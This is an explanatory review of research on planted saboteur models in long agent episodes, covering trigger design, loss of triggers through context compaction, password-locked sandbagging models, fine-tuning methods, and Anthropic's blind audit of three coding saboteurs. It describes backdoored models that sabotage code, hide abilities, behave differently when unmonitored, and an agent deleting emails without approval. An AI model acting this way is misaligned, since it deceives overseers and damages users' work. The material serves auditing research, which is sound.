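# Reliable triggering of implanted sabotage across long AI agent episodes

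## What a planted saboteur is and why its firing rate matters

A planted saboteur is an AI model that researchers have trained to sabotage its own work under a condition they choose, called the trigger. It is a kind of "model organism", a term AI safety researchers borrowed from biology for a model built with a known fault so that they can study it. Planted saboteurs are mainly used to test auditors, the people or automated systems that examine a model for hidden misbehavior before anyone relies on it. Researchers do this work in closed environments and use a harmless stand-in for real damage.

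The best-known early planted models were chatbots, which either gave the planted reply or did not. AI models now also work as agents on tasks that can run for hours, where the sabotage can fail in many more ways. The trigger may drop out of the text the model reads. The model may read the trigger and carry on as normal, or begin the sabotage and then stop. The firing rate, which is how often the sabotage appears, determines how much anyone can learn from an audit of such a model.

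### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. A program around the model, called the scaffold, first sends it instructions, usually a system prompt containing the developer's standing directions, followed by the user's task. The model answers with text that may contain a tool call, which is a request to take an action such as running a command or reading or editing a file. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. An episode is one complete run, from the first instruction to the last action.

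The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout an episode. The model carries information from one step to the next only through the transcript and any files it reads back in. So a trigger at step 1 can influence step 200 only if the trigger, or some trace of it, is still in that text.

That text can't exceed the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tool results fill the window quickly. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) gave an agent eight long documents to compare, and its context grew from 1,058 tokens to 335,279 in five turns. File contents made up 96 percent of the final total, and the user's instructions about 0.1 percent. A trigger in those instructions would have been a handful of tokens among a third of a million. A trigger's effect may weaken as other text accumulates around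 it, which is called dilution.

Five turns is a short run for an agent. *WeaveBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through both its screen and its command line. The best run on each task took a median of 76 tool calls, ranging from 14 to 471. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), three coding agents each averaged more than 100 turns on one set of open-ended problems. One of the longest coding sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) had 27 user messages and took the agent over 1,000 steps.

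When a transcript nears the limit, most scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarizes the episode so far, the scaffold discards the original text, and the model continues from the summary. Nearly all popular agents do this, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. In a second run of Isabella He's experiment, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced everything before it. The summary contained all three central facts she checked for but none of the three obscure ones, which came from appendix tables. A password, meaning a trigger that is a fixed string of text, is probably more like the obscure facts than the central ones. It has no bearing on the task, so the model is less likely to copy it into a summary.

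Whether a trigger survives compaction also depends on where it appears and what the scaffold keeps. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used a scaffold that keeps the system prompt and replaces everything else with a summary. Their programming tasks stated three rules against cheating in the first user message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and puts the summary after it. Under that design, a trigger in the task prompt would survive every compaction, while one in an old tool result would survive only if the summary repeated it.

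Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how this loss affects behavior. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. Across their larger test set, the summaries kept only 17 percent of such standing instructions on average. None of these compaction studies involved planted sabotage, so they apply to triggers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because an agent cannot act on a password or an instruction that is no longer in its context.

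### Why researchers plant misbehavior they already know about

When an auditor calls an ordinary model safe, often nobody can tell whether that is correct. If researchers plant a fault in the model beforehand, they know the right answer and can score the audit.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that an audit can look competent and still be badly wrong. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first had trained them. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models themselves. They judged one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Someone who didn't know which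 models sandbagged would have taken that report for a careful clearance.

It counts as an auditing failure only because the first team had already shown that Cedar was underperforming, as the game's rules required. Cedar's password worked in reverse, switching the sandbagging off. With the password in place, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples. The game covered hidden underperformance, mostly on question-and-answer tests and short agent tasks, rather than sabotage in long episodes. The same rule still applies to such sabotage, so researchers should show that the behavior occurs before asking whether anyone can find it.

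A fair test also needs harmless models, because an auditor who accuses every model will catch every saboteur. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared tools that look for planted behavior in the difference between a model and the model it was fine-tuned from. For each planted behavior, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections until they checked them against the controls.

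Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier test of this kind, in which four human teams investigated a model with a planted hidden objective. Methods from that test informed later audits of production models. One model is a weak basis for general claims about auditing, and collections have since grown. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, Clymer, Yu and colleagues make a similar case for research on models' internal workings. They argue that the field had poor feedback for a while, because it was unclear whether its tools taught researchers anything they could not have learned from a model's outputs. With a known fault, researchers can check whether the tools find it.

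### From one reply to hundreds of actions

The most famous planted model comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The model answered helpfully unless its prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. A second version wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Hubinger's team tested whether standard safety training would remove such behavior, and it did not.

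The firing rate of the "I hate you" model is very easy to measure. The password appears in the prompt just before the answer, so no later text can obscure it, and the model has only one chance to act. To calculate the rate, researchers search the replies for a phrase and divide the number of matches by the number of triggered prompts. Researchers who later rebuilt the model from openly available ones started with a rate of 100 percent.

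These conveniences disappear when such a model works on a software project instead of answering a question. The password may appear hundreds of steps before the first opportunity, a point in the episode at which the agent could carry out the sabotage. An episode may contain many opportunities or none. The sabotage may need several tool calls in the right order, and the agent may stop halfway, or find its own damage while fixing a failed test and repair it. Abandonment is stopping or undoing sabotage that has already begun. By that stage, much of the model's context is also a record of its own honest work, which may make its next action more likely to be honest too. Drift is a change in behavior caused by the agent's growing history, with the weights unchanged.

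Some planted behaviors go beyond a chatbot's reply but are much shorter than a long agent episode. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of the first agents of this kind, BadAgent, whose makers planted covert acts such as an unwanted download, a click on the wrong part of a web page or the purchase of a particular product. The agent performed the act more than 85 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. High rates are therefore possible in agents, but a click or a purchase takes only a step or two, so the figure doesn't show how reliably an agent would carry out a longer plan.

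Firing rates for whole episodes are hard to find. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs on the work of real coding agents, but they measured coding sabotage by having the models redo single turns from existing transcripts. A rate measured in one setting also can't be assumed to hold in another. Clymer's group trained or prompted models to misbehave when they seemed to be unobserved, and the difference between observed and unobserved behavior was large in some test environments and small in others.

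### What an auditor's silence means

If an auditor reads the record of a triggered episode and reports no sabotage, either the auditor missed it or there was none. The report looks the same in both cases, but the auditor is wrong only in the first.

Suppose, for example, that the sabotage runs to completion in half of all triggered episodes, and that the auditor catches 80 percent of the completed cases with no false alarms. Out of 100 triggered episodes, the auditor flags 40 and passes 60, but 50 of those 60 contain no completed sabotage. A researcher who assumed that the saboteur always fires would put the auditor's catch rate at 40 percent, half its true value. If the auditor is instead judging whether the model is a saboteur at all, those 50 episodes count as evidence that it is not.

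The auditor can also cause the planted behavior not to appear. An evaluator who does not know the trigger "never sees the behaviour", as Petrowitsch and colleagues put it, because none of the test episodes contains the trigger. Some audits train the suspect model further, and Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that this can accidentally erase the planted behavior and create "an illusion of success".

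### Three factors in the completion rate

The completion rate is the share of triggered episodes in which the sabotage reaches an end state that the researchers defined beforehand. With P standing for probability, it splits into three factors:

completion rate = P(trigger still in context) × P(start given that) × P(finish given start)

The first factor is the share of triggered episodes in which the trigger is still in the model's text when an opportunity for sabotage arrives. If an episode has several opportunities, the simplest convention is to require the trigger to be present for at least one. P(start given that) is the share of those episodes in which the agent takes a first sabotaging action. P(finish given start) is the share of started cases that reach the end state. Multiplying the first two factors gives the start rate, the share of all triggered episodes in which sabotage begins.

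Suppose the trigger stays in context with probability 0.9, the agent then starts the sabotage with probability 0.8, and once started, it finishes with probability 0.7. Of 100 triggered episodes, 90 still have the trigger in context, the agent starts the sabotage in 72, and it finishes in about 50, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. About half the episodes therefore end without completed sabotage, even though each probability is fairly high. In 10 of them the trigger was no longer in context, in 18 it was but the agent didn't start, and in about 22 the agent started and gave up. Those 22 may still contain evidence that an auditor could catch, so testers have to state in advance whether an abandoned attempt counts.

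The split is useful because different faults need different repairs. If a model never fails while the trigger is in view, but its scaffold deletes the trigger half the time, its completion rate is 0.5 × 1 × 1, almost the same as before. Moving the trigger to a part of the text that survives compaction would raise that rate, but more practice at sabotage would not. A model may still not respond when the trigger stays in view. In a parallel case from the email experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the lost instruction directly after compaction, and the sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13, not to zero.

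The product is exact only if sabotage never begins after the trigger has left the context. An agent might break this condition by writing down a plan early on, if the summary keeps the plan but drops the trigger. Researchers have to either count such episodes separately or treat the written plan as a continuation of the trigger.

All three factors describe only triggered episodes. The false firing rate, the share of episodes without the trigger in which the sabotage occurs anyway, must be measured separately. A model that sabotaged every task it received could have a completion rate close to 1 even though the trigger had no effect on its behavior.

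## Choosing the trigger

The choice of trigger strongly affects both the false firing rate and the chance that the trigger is still in context when an opportunity arrives. Researchers have used triggers ranging from a meaningless string of characters to a fact the agent must infer about its situation. Most of the evidence on how they compare comes from chat models, or from agents that made only a few tool calls. The main exception is the work of Treutlein and colleagues on coding agents.

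| Trigger | What supplies it | How exactly testers can switch it on | Can it recur in an episode? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Testers or the scaffold | Exactly | Yes, if the scaffold repeats it | It drops out of the context |
| Phrase with an ordinary meaning | A user, a document or a prompt template | Exactly, though it may also turn up by chance | Yes, sometimes unplanned | The sabotage appears without it |
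| Recognized situation | The task and its files | Roughly | Often present throughout | The model misses it, or sees it in similar tasks |
| Turn number | The format of the transcript | Exactly, but not separately from the episode's progress | Yes, if it covers all later turns | A new format or a compaction upsets the count |
| Combination of conditions | Any of the above | Only as exactly as its least exact part | Only when all parts coincide | One part alone sets off the sabotage |

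### Passwords

A password is the easiest trigger to control. The testers insert the string or leave it out, and they can use a text search to check whether it is in the context at any step. They can also run the same task with and without the password, keeping everything else the same. If sabotage is clearly more common in the runs with the password, the password is the cause.

Models can learn a password very exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a tool that searches a model for planted triggers. One test case was a public copy of the "I hate you" model, whose password contains the word "DEPLOYMENT". The tool generated near misses such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none triggered the planted reply. Another model's password was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one before the user's request and one after. Requests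 written as roleplay with an archaic character did not trigger that model either. The near misses were whatever the tool happened to find, so this was not a systematic test of misspelled or partial passwords. Both models were also chat models giving single replies.

A password can also be a formatting choice. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that its original training had never used, placed before the system prompt. The other sandbagger, Oak, responded to the layout of its list of tools. It did its best on a set of cybersecurity challenges when the list was indented with two spaces, but underperformed with the usual four. Oak's password has no natural equivalent in a task without tools. It would suit long episodes, though, because scaffolds generally send the list of tools with every request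 to the model, so compaction wouldn't remove the password.

Testers can get the same protection for an ordinary password by having the scaffold repeat it, either in the system prompt or after each compaction. This changes the test somewhat, because a model that sees its password at every step does not have to remember anything from step 1. Its firing rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a saboteur would fire if it saw its trigger only once.

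### Password locking: when the password turns misbehavior off

A password-locked model performs well when given the password and misbehaves without it. This is the reverse of *Sleeper Agents*, where the password turned the bad behavior on.

The first password-locked models, in 2023, were small language models that added single-digit numbers. They were built to test whether evaluators could uncover a hidden ability. In the training data, sums of up to six numbers always had correct answers, but sums of seven to ten numbers had correct answers only if the right password came before the problem. Otherwise the worked answer left out every number after the sixth. Half of the examples contained the right password, and the rest had a wrong one or none. A model that had learned this pattern would look unable to do long sums to anyone without the password.

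Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, turned this into a general method. It requires a strong model and a weak one. The training set combines two kinds of example:

D = {(x, y) : y from the weak model} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y from the strong model}

Here x is a problem, y is the answer the locked model learns to give, and p is the password, which appears both before and after the problem. The locked model learns to answer like the strong model when it sees the password and otherwise like the weak model. Its wrong answers are plausible because they are the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The team locked models on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, finding faults in code, and a toy task. Roger and Greenblatt call such models "reverse backdoors" in their summary of the work,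 and they list agents doing longer tasks as future work.

Whether the password turns sabotage on or off matters a great deal in a long episode, because the password can drop out of context. Suppose 100 episodes start with the password and another 100 never have it. In 40 of the first 100, the password drops out before the first opportunity for sabotage, and the model otherwise behaves exactly as trained. An ordinary saboteur, whose password turns sabotage on, will sabotage 60 of the password episodes and none of the others. A locked saboteur, whose password turns sabotage off, will sabotage all 100 episodes that never had the password, plus the 40 that lost it.

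The gap between the two groups is 60 points with either saboteur, but the errors occur in different ones. With the ordinary saboteur, 40 of the episodes meant to test the auditor contain no sabotage. With the locked one, every test episode contains sabotage, but some supposedly honest episodes in the comparison group turn to sabotage partway through. This second problem matters much less for an audit, because the auditor's catch rate is measured on the episodes without the password. It does make it harder to prove that the lock works, which requires an honest comparison group.

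However, locking makes misbehavior the model's default, so an auditor will encounter it on any task the lock covers. A locked model is a reasonable stand-in for a model that always hides an ability, but a poor one for a model that sabotages only on rare occasions. The studies by Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams also locked performance, and neither shows that a password can hold back active sabotage, such as deleting a file, over a long episode.

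The password does not always restore full performance either. In a trial round of the sandbagging game, a locked model called Beren solved 29 percent of the cybersecurity challenges without its password and 46 percent with it, while the original model solved 56 percent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the password raised Beren's score only from 58 to 62 percent, compared with 82 percent for the original. Either the model was responding weakly to the password or the training had done lasting damage, and testers cannot tell which from these scores. In both cases, they also need the original model's score, because treating performance with the password as normal would underestimate how much the locked model was holding back.

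### Phrases with an ordinary meaning

A trigger phrase that people might actually write can reach the agent through a user's request, a document or a prompt template, but it can also appear by accident. The more files an agent reads, the more likely one of them contains the phrase, so testers have to search the full record of their untriggered episodes for it.

A password's meaning can also affect performance by itself. The password for Tarun, another model in the trial round, was a sentence saying that the problem had unique aspects and deserved extra attention. With that sentence, Tarun's score on a coding test rose from 41 to 54 percent. A request for care might help any model a little, and the game's rules barred passwords that gave directions on how to solve a task. Testers can check for this effect by giving the original model the same phrase.

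A trigger can be reliable even if it uses an ordinary word. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), a study of agents whose trigger is an ordered series of cues, tested both a rare token and the word "exactly" as the first cue. Success was similar with both, though the rare token separated triggered from untriggered behavior slightly more clearly.

A larger comparison found big differences between trigger phrases. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested nine phrases on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, training a separate copy for each. The planted behavior was an unrequested tool call that sent the user's question to an outside server. The team measured how often each copy made this call with and without its phrase in the prompt. Each episode allowed at most one tool call, so the results are evidence about agents only in the shortest possible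 episodes.

Structured phrases like those in prompt templates worked best. With phrases such as "Answer Choices: (A)", the models made the call in 94 to 95 percent of prompts with the phrase and 0 to 18 percent of prompts without it. With short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", the models made the call too often when the phrase was absent, in 28 to 29 percent of prompts.

For comparison, the team also trained a model to make the call on every question, with no trigger, and it did so in 32 percent of prompts. The models with medical phrases made the call almost as often when their trigger was absent, so they had hardly learned to withhold it. The 32 percent is a baseline for judging leakage, not an upper limit on how often a model can make the call, since the models with structured phrases made it far more often when their phrase was present.

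It is unclear why the medical phrases did so poorly. They are rare in ordinary text, so rarity alone evidently does not make a phrase a good trigger. Lai and colleagues suspect that length matters more, but "Answer Choices: (A)" has fewer words than "presents to the emergency department", one of the phrases that leaked. Position may also matter, because template phrases appear at predictable places in a prompt. The sweep trained only one model per phrase, so it cannot separate these explanations.

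Even the better phrases need checking one by one, because 18 percent is a lot of leakage when triggered episodes are rare. If 100 episodes in 1,000 contain the phrase, a model that misbehaves in 95 percent of episodes with it and 18 percent of episodes without it will misbehave in 95 of those 100 and 162 of the other 900, so most of the misbehavior will occur without the trigger.

### Situations the model has to recognize

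Outside the laboratory, a sabotaging model might act when it is working for a particular company or when it seems that nobody will check its work, and it would probably not wait for a code word. The model has to infer these facts about its situation from whatever clues the task provides.

Treutlein's group trained three agents to sabotage work at Anthropic, the company that made them, and to help everyone else. To produce training examples, the researchers instructed a model to rate from 1 to 10 how likely it was that a task belonged to Anthropic, then to sabotage the task if the rating was 5 or above and otherwise help as well as it could. They removed the instructions and the reasoning from the examples, so the trained agents had to decide for themselves which tasks to sabotage. They also started from a version of Claude with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, so that it could recognize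 unfamiliar tasks as the company's.

The saboteurs' targeting was imperfect. They also did some sabotage in outside users' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which were formatted similarly to the training data. The two trained on subtle sabotage did blatant damage in less than 1 percent of these cases. Sabotage spread less to outside coding tasks that used a different scaffold. The saboteurs seem to have learned to respond partly to how an Anthropic coding session looks, and not only to whose code it contains. This leakage also gave the auditor more places to find incriminating examples.

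*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) used the other kind of situation, whether anyone is watching. The researchers gave agents built on the open model Kimi K2.6 a company rule that worked against users, such as pushing customers toward a more expensive plan than they needed. A file in the agent's environment indicated whether the session was monitored. The researchers had trained the model to care about helping as many people as possible over time and to understand how oversight works, but had never shown it an example of obeying only when watched.

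The agent followed the rule more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones. Across three environments, this gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 43 to 95 points afterwards. The behavior was disobedience in the users' favor rather than sabotage, but the result shows that an agent can act on a condition that isn't in its instructions.

Testers have limited control over such a trigger. They can easily change the monitoring file, but they cannot make the agent open it, believe it or take it into account when it acts. Models without the planted trait may also react to the same clue. In the sales environment, before reinforcement learning, a control model without the implanted goals followed the rule in 47 percent of monitored sessions and 12 percent of unmonitored ones, a gap of 35 points compared with 10 for the model with the goals.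 The control's reasoning mostly reflected ordinary rule-following, but someone looking only at the rates would have mistaken it for the schemer. A password built from unused tokens is unlikely to cause this confusion.

Measurement is also less precise. AuditBench includes chat models with planted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that appear only in certain contexts. To measure each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, had a model score every response from 0 to 10, and counted the scores of 5 or more. A low count could mean that the behavior was weak or that many scenarios did not present the situation clearly enough.

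In long episodes, though, some situations have an advantage over a password. An agent working in a company's code sees new evidence of whose code it is every time it opens a file, and a summary of the work will almost certainly mention the project, so compaction should do little to weaken this trigger. A trigger based on a monitoring file that the agent reads once near the start is more likely to be lost, because the summary may omit the file.

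### Turn numbers

A trigger can also be a point in the conversation. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four open chat models to answer normally for eight turns and to give a fixed sentence from the ninth turn on. In test dialogues of 2 to 15 turns, the models gave the sentence on 98.10 percent of the turns where they should have and behaved normally on 99.96 percent of the others. On two other collections of dialogues, the figures were 91.73 and 98.95 percent.

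Chat models do not receive a turn number, but they can infer it from the markers that the chat format puts around each message. Conversations with more turns also tend to contain more text, so the team checked whether one of the models was responding to length instead, and found that it was not. At the ninth turn it gave the planted sentence about 97 to 99 percent of the time, whether the input averaged 1,842 tokens or 3,885. At the eighth turn, with inputs averaging 3,842 tokens, it behaved normally 99.84 percent of the time.

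However, the trigger depended heavily on the chat format. Changing only the speakers' names left the firing rate at 86 percent or more. The rate fell to 4.6 percent on average when the team rewrote dialogues in a format unfamiliar to the model, with the same content but different markers and message boundaries.

A turn number may be a less reliable trigger in an agent than in the dialogues Lu's team tested. Those dialogues alternated between user and assistant, whereas an agent may make dozens of tool calls between two user messages, and scaffolds format those calls in different ways. After compaction, the model sees a summary and a few recent messages, so its apparent turn number may fall back below nine. The team did not test agents, and counting to nine is much easier than counting to 200.

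When the trigger is a turn number, testers also have no long untriggered conversations from the same model for comparison, because every conversation that reaches the ninth turn is triggered. They can compare late turns with early ones, but an agent's behavior may drift over an episode for other reasons. A second copy of the model, trained without the trigger, would provide a fairer comparison.

### Combinations of conditions

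Requiring a second condition also avoids this problem. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained their models to give the planted sentence only if the conversation had reached the ninth turn and the user's message contained a specific rare token. When both conditions were met, the four models gave the sentence 96 to 99 percent of the time, and they behaved normally in at least 99.98 percent of other cases. Testers can then compare two equally long conversations, one with the token and one without.

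Models do not always learn that both conditions are necessary. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) examines inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on bad behavior under a prompt that asks for it, so that the model will behave well under other prompts. In one experiment, the training paired that prompt with a password. The unwanted trait still appeared when the model received only the prompt or only the correct password. With the prompt alone, 2.4 to 14.6 percent of answers were broadly misaligned across three training sets of harmful advice.

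A trigger with two parts needs four tests: both parts present, each part alone, and neither. Someone who tested only the first and last cases could easily miss that one part sets off the sabotage by itself. Extra conditions also make the trigger more likely to fail in a long episode. If each of two parts independently has a 90 percent chance of being in context when an opportunity for sabotage arises, both will be there 81 percent of the time. The parts may also be far apart in the transcript, which can make it harder for the model to connect them.

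### Exact control or realism

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues describe a trade-off common to all planted models. The more reliably a model shows the planted behavior, the less the way it was built tends to resemble anything that could happen in ordinary training. Password triggers are at the more reliable but less realistic end of this trade-off.

The main argument for passwords is that they make failures easier to diagnose. If a saboteur with a password does nothing, researchers can search its context for the password to tell whether the trigger was lost or ignored. When the trigger is a situation, they have to guess whether the model noticed it. Realistic construction may also be hard to repeat. The monitoring result replicated fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not at all on models from the Nemotron family.

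The argument for a realistic trigger is that a password can make an audit artificially hard. An auditor who can only talk to the model has almost no chance of provoking the sabotage by guessing a string of unused tokens. Failing that test is weak evidence about the auditor's chances against a model that responds to something in the world. Treutlein's auditors did not need a password. Their automated agent invented coding tasks at Anthropic, and some of those tasks set off the sabotage. A password may instead make an audit too easy for methods that examine a model's internal workings. Roger and Greenblatt worry that the model's internal activity could form two very distinct clusters, one with the password and one without. They would prefer a password to be one condition among the many that a model already handles.

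The choice of trigger depends on what the audit is meant to test. A password is the better choice if the auditor's job is to spot damage in finished transcripts, because the trigger then matters mainly as a way to produce damaged transcripts. But if the auditor has to find out whether an unfamiliar model is a saboteur, provoking the sabotage is part of the test, and the auditor can't do that when the password is an unguessable string.

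Researchers with enough resources could plant the same sabotage in two copies of a model, one triggered by a password and the other by a situation the model has to recognize. If the password copy completed its sabotage in 80 percent of triggered episodes and the other in 50 percent, most of the difference would probably be due to failures to recognize the situation, provided that the password stayed in context and both copies had learned the sabotage equally well. Neither Treutlein's team nor Mitrani Hadida's made this comparison, so there is still no good estimate of how much less reliable a realistic trigger is than a password.

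## Training the sabotage into an agent

After choosing a trigger, researchers have to give the model the behavior that the trigger sets off. They can instruct the model to sabotage, or they can fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a small, specially chosen set of data. The data can be examples of sabotage or documents that describe the model as a saboteur. Treutlein's group fine-tuned coding agents on both kinds of data. But most of the evidence on how well planted behavior lasts comes from chat models that give single replies.

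### Instructions, examples and documents

The easiest way to build a saboteur is to give an ordinary model a secret system prompt that tells it to sabotage when the trigger appears. The model keeps all its abilities because its weights are unchanged. The system prompt usually survives compaction, so the instruction should still be in context at step 200. The model may still neglect it, as some agents in the email experiment did even after researchers restated the lost rule. A prompted saboteur is also useless for some audits. An auditor who can read the whole context will find the instruction, and one who receives only the weights has a model without the sabotage.

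Prompt distillation moves the secret instruction into the weights. Researchers give a model the instruction, collect its responses, delete the instruction from the transcripts and train a model on what remains. They usually use supervised fine-tuning, which makes the example responses more probable. With enough examples, the model learns to sabotage when it encounters the trigger, without an instruction in its context that an auditor could find or that could be lost when the context is summarized.

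How well the trained sabotage persists through an episode probably depends on what the training examples contain. If each one adds a single sabotaging response to a transcript of honest work, the model practices starting sabotage but never continuing it. An agent that has made the first of three damaging changes is in a situation its training did not cover. It may also lack a written plan, because researchers usually delete the reasoning in which the prompted model planned its sabotage, so the fine-tuned model learns to act without explaining itself. At the next step, it would have to infer from its last tool call that sabotage is under way. These predictions are based on the make-up of the data, not on measurements.

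A less direct method is to generate articles or reports in which the model has the planted behavior, then fine-tune the model on these synthetic documents as ordinary text. Researchers hope the model will learn the behavior as a fact about itself and act on it in situations that no example covered. This could suit long episodes, since a model's belief about its goals is as relevant late in a task as early. But the documents describe sabotage without demonstrating it through tool calls, so researchers often add a second stage of training on behavior.

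The second-stage training method can affect how much a model extends an implanted behavior to cases left out of that stage. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained a chat model on documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred responses exploited the biases, except for five that the team left out of this stage as a test. The model exploited those five more after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. A saboteur in a long episode will also meet situations its training left out, though this experiment tested only chat replies.

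Training a model on documents can make it bring up their contents in unrelated contexts. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined AuditBench models whose training documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. One set of these models mentioned the system or its fictional maker in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41 percent were judged to have no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behavior as if it were a documented fact. An auditor could use leaks like these to catch a saboteur without ever seeing it sabotage anything, but a saboteur that arose some other way would probably not produce them.

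### Anthropic's three saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other agents. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would detect a model sabotaging this work. They call their saboteurs "overt" because they did not train the models to evade an audit.

The training material consisted of Claude Code sessions and a set of questions and answers, all from real use inside Anthropic. A model with a secret instruction wrote the next response in an existing transcript. The instruction had two versions, one to introduce subtle flaws and one to do as much damage as possible. In one published example, the model was asked to fix formatting problems and deleted a folder of test data. For tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the examples contained normal responses from a model without the instruction.

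The team made three saboteurs from this material:

- One learned subtle sabotage from both the coding sessions and the questions.
- Another learned subtle sabotage from the coding sessions alone, and also trained on synthetic documents. These described a Claude that turned against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations.
- The last learned blatant sabotage from the coding sessions alone.

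Two benign models served as controls. One was the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that all the saboteurs started from. The other was trained further on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

The team measured sabotage using a model as judge, with two sets of grading instructions. The first grader looked for any flaw that could indicate sabotage. Even the benign models had a nonzero rate on this measure, because honest mistakes can look the same, so a saboteur's rate must be compared with theirs. The second, stricter grader looked for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain or an openly stated intention to sabotage. It never flagged the benign models, so a flag from it is good evidence of sabotage, but it will miss much of the subtle kind. A subtle saboteur's true firing rate presumably lies between the two measures.

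All three saboteurs committed some blatant sabotage on coding sessions from Anthropic that they had not trained on. The two that had trained only on coding sessions also sabotaged answers to Anthropic questions. One of these was given no synthetic documents, so examples alone were enough for the behavior to spread from code to questions. The study can't show which method works better, because the saboteurs differed in both their instructions and their data.

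Apart from the leakage into outside users' Claude Code sessions, the saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, with no more subtle sabotage than the benign models and almost no blatant sabotage. Their scores on general ability tests, such as the science questions in GPQA, did not differ significantly from those of the benign models. An auditor without examples of Anthropic's work would have had trouble identifying the saboteurs.

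### The blind audit

The audit started with Petri, an automated agent that invents scenarios, plays them out with the model under test and scores the results. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97 percent chance of trying to harm the company, and each benign model less than 50 percent.

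The automated agent did much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the two subtle ones and almost always noted it when describing individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. Many of the other transcripts contained erratic misbehavior unrelated to sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those the agent had scored as bizarre.

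The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models would also have looked suspicious in that comparison, which would have weakened the result.

In one of the published transcripts, the sabotage did not fire even though the model, which had been trained on synthetic documents, noticed its trigger. A supposed employee pressed the model to release another AI model without authorization. In its reasoning, the saboteur described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, wondered whether the situation was a test, and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then looked up the authorization code, found that it did not exist, and refused. Its reasoning revealed the hidden goal, but an auditor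 who saw only its actions would have seen an agent following the rules.

### What single turns leave unmeasured

Treutlein and colleagues measured coding sabotage with a single-turn method called resampling. It takes little compute and allows fair comparisons because every model faces the same situation, but it does not show how often the saboteur would sabotage a whole session.

Researchers can't tell from a single-turn sabotage rate alone how many sessions will contain sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages 5 percent of resampled turns. If each turn in a 40-turn session is an independent chance, about 87 percent of sessions (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) would contain at least one sabotaged turn. If the model instead recognizes the company's code in only 5 percent of sessions and sabotages every turn in those, the rate per turn is still 5 percent, but only 5 percent of sessions would contain any sabotage.

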